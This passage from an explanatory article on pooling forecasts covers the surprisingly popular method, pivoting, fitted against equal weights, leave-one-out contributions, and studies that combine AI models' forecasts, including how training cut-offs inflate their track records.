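No rule based on votes and confidence could get both questions right, because the first three rows are the same. The predictions separate them.

In tests with 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions where people also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. It worked best on state capitals, where it made 48% fewer errors than the majority vote. On general knowledge the reduction was only 14%, partly because people mostly predicted a nearly even split, which left little room for surprise.

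The method also helped with the prices of artworks. Everyone knows that expensive works are rare, so each person leans towards a low price, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method in effect required about 25% of the votes to choose a high price, instead of 50%.

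These questions had answers that some people could know or estimate well. With forecasts, the evidence may be misleading, and Prelec and colleagues accept that the method can then at best find the answer that fits the evidence. Someone who wants a particular answer to win can also cheat by predicting that few people will choose it. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people for accurate predictions.

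The method also chooses between answers rather than giving a probability, and it needs a fairly large crowd. In the pool of ten, one vote for closure is 10% of the total. If people predicted that 3% would vote for closure, that one vote would make closure surprisingly popular even if the tenth forecaster had guessed.

### Pivoting

In 2019, Palley and Soll proposed a related method for numerical estimates, called *pivoting*. Each person gives an estimate and also predicts the average of everyone else's estimates. If the actual average is higher than the average prediction, some people probably have private evidence for a higher number, and the forecast should move above the actual average.

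Suppose a large group of engineers is forecasting how long a bridge repair will take. All of them have read the plans, which suggest 60 days. Half have also visited the bridge, each looking at a different part, and their visits suggest 100 days on average, which is correct. Those who visited give the plans and their own visit equal weight, so their forecasts average 80 days. The others forecast 60, so the simple average of all the forecasts is 70.

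The engineers who stayed at home expect everyone to say 60 days. Those who visited know that half of their colleagues have seen only the plans and that the other half will give the plans some weight, so their best prediction of the average is 65. The average prediction is therefore 62.5 days, 7.5 below the actual average.

Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, compares several ways to use that gap:

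| Method | Calculation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 70 | 70 |
| Minimal pivot | 70 + 7.5 | 77.5 |
| Neutral pivot | 70 + 2 × 7.5 | 85 |
| Full correction | 70 + 4 × 7.5 | 100 |

The full correction divides the gap by the product of the share of people with private evidence and the weight they give it, here 0.5 × 0.5. Someone running a pool rarely knows either number, and underestimating either makes the correction too large. Rilling recommends the neutral pivot because, in a large crowd that fits the model, it is the largest fixed correction that can't have a higher expected squared error than the simple average.

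He tested it on twelve sets of data. It beat the simple average in all of them, significantly so in ten, and it was the best of seven methods in eight. Some of the results were:

| Task | Simple average | Median | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 437 | 399 | 382 |
| Grocery prices | 8.90 | 9.13 | 8.32 | 7.79 |
| General knowledge, middle difficulty | 0.428 | 0.435 | 0.394 | 0.364 |
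| Basketball, round of 64 | 0.434 | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.431 |
| Coins, informed people share evidence | 9.30 | 10.27 | 8.53 | 8.54 |

*(Square root of the mean squared error.)*

The gain was tiny for basketball, the only one of these tasks about future events, perhaps because the participants had little private information about the games. In the last row, the informed people had all seen the same extra coin tosses. Rilling's guarantee doesn't cover that case, and doubling the correction brought no benefit.

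Pivoting also depends on people making sensible predictions about one another, which is harder than it sounds. In a small pool, one careless prediction can change the result a lot.

In the pool of ten, suppose all the forecasters, including the tenth, expect the others to average 10%. The neutral pivot then gives 18% + 2 × 8%, or 34%. If the tenth instead expects the others to say 90%, the average prediction of others' forecasts rises to 18% and the pivot leaves the forecast at 18%. An outlier who expected to be alone may know something that the others don't, while one who expected agreement has probably misjudged what the others know. Asking forecasters what they expect others to say takes little effort, but a crank who is used to being ignored would also expect to be alone, and the pivot would again give 34%.

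## Setting weights and testing what each forecast adds

A manager who has the members' past forecasts can fit a weight for each member instead of weighting them equally. In theory the best weights can't do worse than equal ones, because equal weights are among the options, but in practice the simple average often does better than fitted weights. Economists call this the *forecast combination puzzle*. Wang and colleagues report that an equally weighted combination came third on yearly series in the M4 competition, ahead of many methods that were more elaborate.

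### Why equal weights often beat fitted ones

Suppose two engineers each have a mean squared error of 100, and the product of their errors averages 80. Equal weights are best and give a mean squared error of 90. A manager who doesn't know that equal weights are best puts the engineers' past errors into the best-weight formula from the second section.

| Past repairs in the record | Typical distance of the fitted weight from 0.5 | Pool's expected error |
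|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.87 | 120 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 101 |
| 25 | 0.31 | 94 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 91 |

*(Normally distributed errors with no bias. Negative weights allowed.)*

With five past repairs, the formula could easily give one engineer a weight of 1.37 and the other −0.37. The expected error is then higher than with either engineer alone. The weights vary so much because the two engineers usually make similar estimates, so a short record is weak evidence of who deserves more weight. Ruling out negative weights would limit the damage, since weights between 0 and 1 can't push the expected error above 100.

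Fitted weights can do worse than equal weights even when one engineer is more accurate than the other. If the engineers' mean squared errors are 90 and 110, and the best weights are 0.75 and 0.25, those weights lower the pooled error only to 87.5, from 90 with equal weights. The manager needs a record of about 37 repairs before fitted weights do as well as equal ones.

Elliott's rule of thumb is that fitting weights for m members on T past questions raises the error above that of the best weights by a fraction of about (m − 1)/T, and by more if the record is short. (The weights sum to one, so only m − 1 of them are free.) This increase doesn't depend on how similar the members are, because similar members make the weights less stable but also make a wrong weight less harmful.

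The possible gain, however, does depend on similarity. For the three equally accurate members in the second section, Elliott's limit on the gain was 11%. With 20 past questions, fitting the weights loses about 10%, which offsets nearly all of the largest possible gain. If the errors of the two most useful members correlate at 0.4, the limit is below 5%, and the loss from fitting doesn't fall to 5% until there are 40 past questions.

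Equal weights can also be exactly right when members differ in accuracy. This happens whenever the average product of a member's errors with the simple average's errors is the same for every member. A less accurate engineer can meet this condition if their errors overlap less with the others' errors.

Elliott tested fitted weights on forecasts of US output in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. He took all 9,015 trios of economists with at least 15 quarters in common since 1980. For each trio, he fitted weights to the first two-thirds of the quarters and tested them on the rest. The simple average was more accurate than the weighted one in 64% of trios. Many trios share members and quarters, so this is much weaker evidence than 9,015 separate tests would be. But some of the weights were fitted to only ten quarters, and we would expect those to do badly, given the arithmetic above.

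As a compromise, he also averaged every subset of two or more members and kept the subset with the lowest past error. Four members have only 11 such subsets, and the method doesn't require fitting any weights.

| Method | Most accurate of the three | Least accurate of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 28% of trios | 59% |
| Simple average | 45% | 29% |
| Best past subset | 27% | 12% |

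The subset with the best past performance came first less often than the simple average, but it came last much less often. A manager who mainly wants to avoid a bad pool might reasonably prefer it.

### Scoring the pool with and without each member

A manager can also keep equal weights and check whether each member helps. A member's *leave-one-out contribution* is the difference between the pool's score with that member and its score without them.

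This can give a very different answer from the member's own score. Suppose nine people forecast 90%, a tenth forecasts 5%, and the true chance is 70%. The tenth forecast is 65 percentage points too low, by far the worst of the ten. But it moves the simple average from 90% to 81.5%, which is 11.5 points too high instead of 20. An analysis in the Metaculus Journal uses a similar example and also describes the reverse. If the crowd forecasts 97%, someone else forecasts 90% and the event happens, that person scores well but has probably made the crowd's forecast worse. Someone who copies the crowd can also score well while adding little.

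In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen tested contributions using forecasts from a website where 1,233 volunteers predicted 104 political, military and economic events. They calculated contributions for the 420 volunteers who had answered at least ten questions. About 220 of these had made the crowd more accurate on average, and the researchers weighted them in proportion to their contributions.

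| Pool | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of all 1,233 | 0.164 |
| Simple average of the 420 | 0.163 |
| Simple average of the positive contributors | 0.135 |
| Positive contributors, weighted by contribution | 0.117 |
| The 420, weighted by their own accuracy | 0.227 |

*(Converted from a scale of 0 to 100. The weights for each event came from the other events.)*

About 60% of the gain came from leaving out people with negative contributions, and the rest from the unequal weights.

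Weighting by accuracy did surprisingly badly compared with the simple average. The volunteers chose their own questions, so some may have scored well by picking easy ones. Measuring each person's contribution avoids this problem, because it compares the crowd's forecast with and without that person on the same question. But nearly equal weights would have scored about the same as the simple average, so the accuracy weights must have relied heavily on some people. More equal weights might have done better.

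The weights in the table could be based on events that came later than the one being forecast. Budescu and Chen therefore added 90 new events and updated the weights only as each one resolved. Contribution weights lowered the Brier score from 0.164 to 0.121 and did better on 71 of the 90 events. On the 16 economic events, however, they raised it from 0.163 to 0.214. Only about ten people per economic event had positive contributions, so a few poor forecasts could make the pooled forecast much worse.

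A second test used the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1999 to 2011. The economists gave probabilities for different ranges of inflation and growth. Scores ran from 0 to 100, with higher being better, and giving every range the same probability would have earned 57.2.

| Pool | Inflation | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 57.9 | 53.4 |
| Positive contributors, equal weights | 60.3 | 54.4 |
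| Positive contributors, weighted by contribution | 61.0 | 54.5 |

For growth, every pool did worse than assigning equal probabilities to all outcomes, so there was little knowledge for any weights to use. For inflation, the best result, 62.6, came from an equally weighted average of the top six contributors, though nobody knew beforehand that six would be the best number. When the researchers kept fewer than 16 people, equal weights did better than contribution weights, another example of the combination puzzle.

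Of the 76 economists who made at least ten inflation forecasts, 15 had scores below 57.2 but made positive contributions on average. Some did poorly at first and well later, or the reverse, so updating the weights each year could make use of their good periods.

The Metaculus analysis, by one of the company's employees, found smaller effects. More than 90% of individual contributions changed the community prediction's Brier score by no more than 2%. Users with an average Brier score of about 0.25, no better than always answering 50%, were about as likely to improve the community prediction as to worsen it.

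The average forecast improved the community prediction, but the average user made it slightly worse. This can happen when the best contributors forecast most often. Suppose one user makes 200 forecasts that each lower the Brier score by 0.001, and four users make five forecasts each that raise it by 0.002. The average forecast then improves the prediction, even though four of the five users make it worse. Among Metaculus users with at least 100 forecasts, the average contribution was positive.

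These contributions also depend on the pooling rule. Because the community prediction is a median, a forecast of 5% may move a median of 90% no further than a forecast of 85% would. Submitting a forecast equal to the current median could change the score by more than 10%, apparently because it made the median slower to move later. A manager should calculate contributions with the rule the pool will use.

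Contributions can also be misleading when members duplicate one another. Suppose four engineers each have a mean squared error of 100. A and B always make identical errors, as do C and D, but the two pairs' errors are unrelated. The simple average of all four has an error of 50. Dropping either C or D raises it to only 55.6, so neither seems to matter much, but dropping both raises it to 100. It is safer to remove one member at a time and recalculate everyone else's contribution after each removal.

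### When two weaker AI models beat a stronger one

Weights are easier to fit when there are few members and many past questions. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, studied this case with data from ForecastBench, which collects AI models' forecasts of future events. They sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 questions that all its models had answered. To see whether two weaker models could match the strongest model in their group, they fitted weights for each of 1,121 pairs on half the questions and tested them on the other half.

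| Rule | Pairs that matched or beat the strongest model | Pairs that matched or beat both their own members |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights on probabilities | 28% | 96% |
| Fitted weights on log odds | 7% | 91% |
| Simple average | 6% | 66% |
| Log-odds mean | 5% | 61% |

This is consistent with the economists' results. With two weights and at least 500 questions to fit them on, estimation error should make the pooled forecast less than 1% worse. In groups with at least 4,000 shared questions, fitted weights on probabilities succeeded more often, in 67% of 97 pairs, although these groups also contained different models.

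The weights didn't have to sum to one, however, so fitting could lower all of a pair's probabilities as well as choose between its members. One successful pair gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a weight of 0.53 and GPT-4o a weight of 0.13. If both models' forecasts were 90%, the pool's was about 60%. In all five groups that Peng and colleagues single out as those where pairing helped most, the best pair's weights summed to between 0.66 and 0.79. In a separate test on financial questions, one "pair" gave its second member a weight of zero, so it was just Claude 3.5 Sonnet with every probability multiplied by 0.54. It still beat the strongest model, with a score of 0.201 against 0.247.

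Peng and colleagues checked whether correcting a single model's probabilities could explain the gains from pairing. They fitted a calibration curve to each weaker model and took the best corrected model in each group. This model matched or beat the strongest model in 7 of the 16 groups, while the best pair did so in 11. The corrected model matched the best pair in only 2 groups. So recalibration explains part of the gain, and pairing seems to add to it.

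The comparison favours the pairs, though. A group of 16 models has 15 weaker models but 105 pairs of them, so the best pair is more likely to owe its score to luck. The calibration curve also differed from the simple multiplication that the pairs could use. A closer test would fit one weight to each model on its own and correct the strongest model's forecasts too.

The researchers also identified the strongest model and the best pairs from their scores on the test questions, which makes the result of 11 groups out of 16 better than a manager could expect. The 28% figure doesn't depend on picking the best pair, but it means a pair chosen at random would usually fail, and the study gives no way to recognise a good pair beforehand. A pair that cost less than the strongest model, judged by input price, matched or beat it in only 2 of the 16 groups.

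Larger pools brought little improvement. With fitted weights on probabilities, at least one two-member pool matched or beat the strongest model in 11 groups. The count was 12 for pools of three and 11 for pools of four or five. There are many more possible pools of five than of two, so the best pool of five should have looked better by luck alone.

One flaw in the main test is that the random split could separate parts of the same question, such as whether it would rain in both of two cities or only in one, putting one part among the fitting questions and another among the test questions. In separate analyses of politics and finance, the researchers kept the parts together. Fitted pairs matched or beat the strongest model 22% of the time in politics and 82% in finance. The strongest models in finance had Brier scores of 0.21 to 0.25, so there was plenty of room for a correction to help.

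### Fifteen AI models against a constant 50%

Douven fitted weights for many more members, using a much shorter record. He set weights for 15 AI models by logistic regression on 160 earlier questions, then tested the weights on the 94 later questions from the comparison of pooling rules. Logistic regression adds up the weighted forecasts and converts the total to a probability.

| Forecast | Brier score |
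|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.313 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Constant 50% | 0.250 |
| Fitted weights | 0.241 |

The fitted weights lowered the score by 0.072, but always answering 50% would have lowered it by 0.063. Much of the gain may therefore have come from pulling overconfident forecasts toward 50%.

Some of the improvement probably came from real information. Given one true and one false statement, the fitted weights gave the true one a higher probability 63% of the time, compared with 50% for the simple average. Pulling every forecast toward the middle can't change which statement gets the higher probability. With 94 questions, 63% is a little more than two standard errors above chance.

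Douven also looked for a short formula that would imitate the neural network. The simplest useful one subtracts Claude Haiku 4.5's probability from Gemini Pro's and converts the difference to a probability. It scored 0.243 on the 94 questions, and he takes this as a sign that a few complementary error patterns explain the benefit. But the formula can't give a probability below 27% or above 73%, so it avoids confident mistakes regardless of the two models' forecasts. Also, 48 of the 94 questions were used to find the formula.

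The size of a model's weight, ignoring its sign, correlated 0.48 with the independence of its errors and −0.08 with its accuracy. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher forecast from one of those models lowered the pooled forecast. Douven concludes that the weighting makes use of differences in the models' errors instead of picking out the best models.

That is possible, and it fits the earlier finding that Grok 4 was the hardest model to replace in another pool despite ranking third. But a correlation of 0.48 among 15 models would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Fitting 15 weights to 160 questions also leaves considerable estimation error, and similar members can receive large weights of opposite sign by chance, as the two engineers did. The evidence would be more convincing if weights fitted to different questions were negative for the same models.

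### Track records that include remembered answers

An AI model's record can look better than it should if the text it was trained on, which runs up to a cut-off date, reported how some of the questions turned out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the right side of 50% for 70% of the questions that resolved before its cut-off and 44% of those that resolved later. Douven found that all 11 models with questions on both sides of their cut-off did better on the earlier ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points.

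Testing only on questions that resolved after every model's cut-off can change which models seem worth keeping. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second on all 208 questions but ninth on the 94 that met this condition, while Llama 3.1 8B rose from 14th to sixth. Across all 15 models, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.53. The average of the five small models had a Brier score 36% higher than the average of the ten larger ones on all 208 questions, but only 9% higher on the 94.

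Some of the reshuffling is probably noise, since most models did little better than guessing on the later questions and there were only 94 of them. The narrower gap between small and large models is less likely to be due to which questions Douven added, because the gap was 13% when he used only the 48 later questions from the original set.

Weights fitted to such a record favour models that remember the outcomes, which won't help with new questions. Douven's weights have this problem, because the 160 questions he fitted them to all resolved before the latest cut-off. He argues that this should have made the weights less accurate on the test questions, not more. ForecastBench avoids the problem by collecting forecasts before the outcomes are known. An engineer's record would have a similar fault if some of the estimates were made after the repair had begun.

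### Testing a set of weights

A manager can reduce the cost of fitting by *shrinking* the weights, which means moving each one part of the way back to an equal share. Let g be the amount by which the best weights would improve on equal ones, and e the expected cost of fitting. If the fitted weights are right on average, then

**best share of the fitted weights to keep = g/(g + e)**

For the engineers with mean squared errors of 90 and 110, g is 2.5. With a record of 12 repairs, e is 8.75, so the manager should keep 22% of the difference between fitted and equal weights. If the formula gives weights of 1.1 and −0.1, shrinking changes them to 0.63 and 0.37. The expected error is 89.4 with shrunken weights, 90 with equal weights and 96.3 with fitted weights.

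Nobody knows g in practice, so the manager has to choose the amount of shrinking from the record, along with everything else:

1. Collect past questions that every member answered by the same date. Leave out any that resolved before an AI member's training cut-off.
2. Set aside the latest third for testing, keeping questions about the same event together.
3. Divide the earlier questions into five blocks. Fit the weights to four blocks, try keeping 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the difference from equal weights, and score each version on the fifth. Repeat until each block has served as the test, then choose the share with the best average score.
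4. Refit the weights to all the earlier questions, apply the chosen share, and score the result on the questions set aside.
5. On the same questions, score the simple average, the simple average after recalibration, and a constant forecast at the base rate. Take the calibration curve and the base rate from the earlier questions only.
6. Resample the test questions, as when choosing a pool's size, to see whether the weighted pool's lead is larger than the noise.

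The recalibrated average is a useful comparison because the gains in both AI studies may have come partly from correcting the models' probabilities. If the weighted pool can't beat it, the manager needs a calibration curve more than a set of weights. A manager who changes the weights after seeing the test scores needs new test questions.

Huang and colleagues offer a formal test for records too short to divide this way. The test assumes that the simple average is the better choice, then finds the true biases, accuracies and error correlations that would be most likely to produce a record like the one observed under that assumption. It then calculates how often those conditions would produce a record at least as unusual. If that probability is below 5%, the manager uses the weights.

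They used five simulated judges, with 32 to 256 past judgments each, to compare their test with *cross-validation*, the method of rotating blocks in step 3.

| Weights | Wrongly accepted: formal test | Wrongly accepted: cross-validation | Rightly accepted: formal test | Rightly accepted: cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top three judges, weighted equally | 3% | 9% | 86% | 83% |
| Fitted best weights | 11% | 17% | 91% | 80% |
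| Contribution weights | 41% | 37% | 81% | 76% |

*(The first two columns cover cases where the simple average was better, and the last two cases where the weights were better.)*

The formal test did better than cross-validation for the first two kinds of weights. Both methods accepted contribution weights in about four in ten cases where the simple average was better, so a manager should also try those weights on new questions before relying on them.
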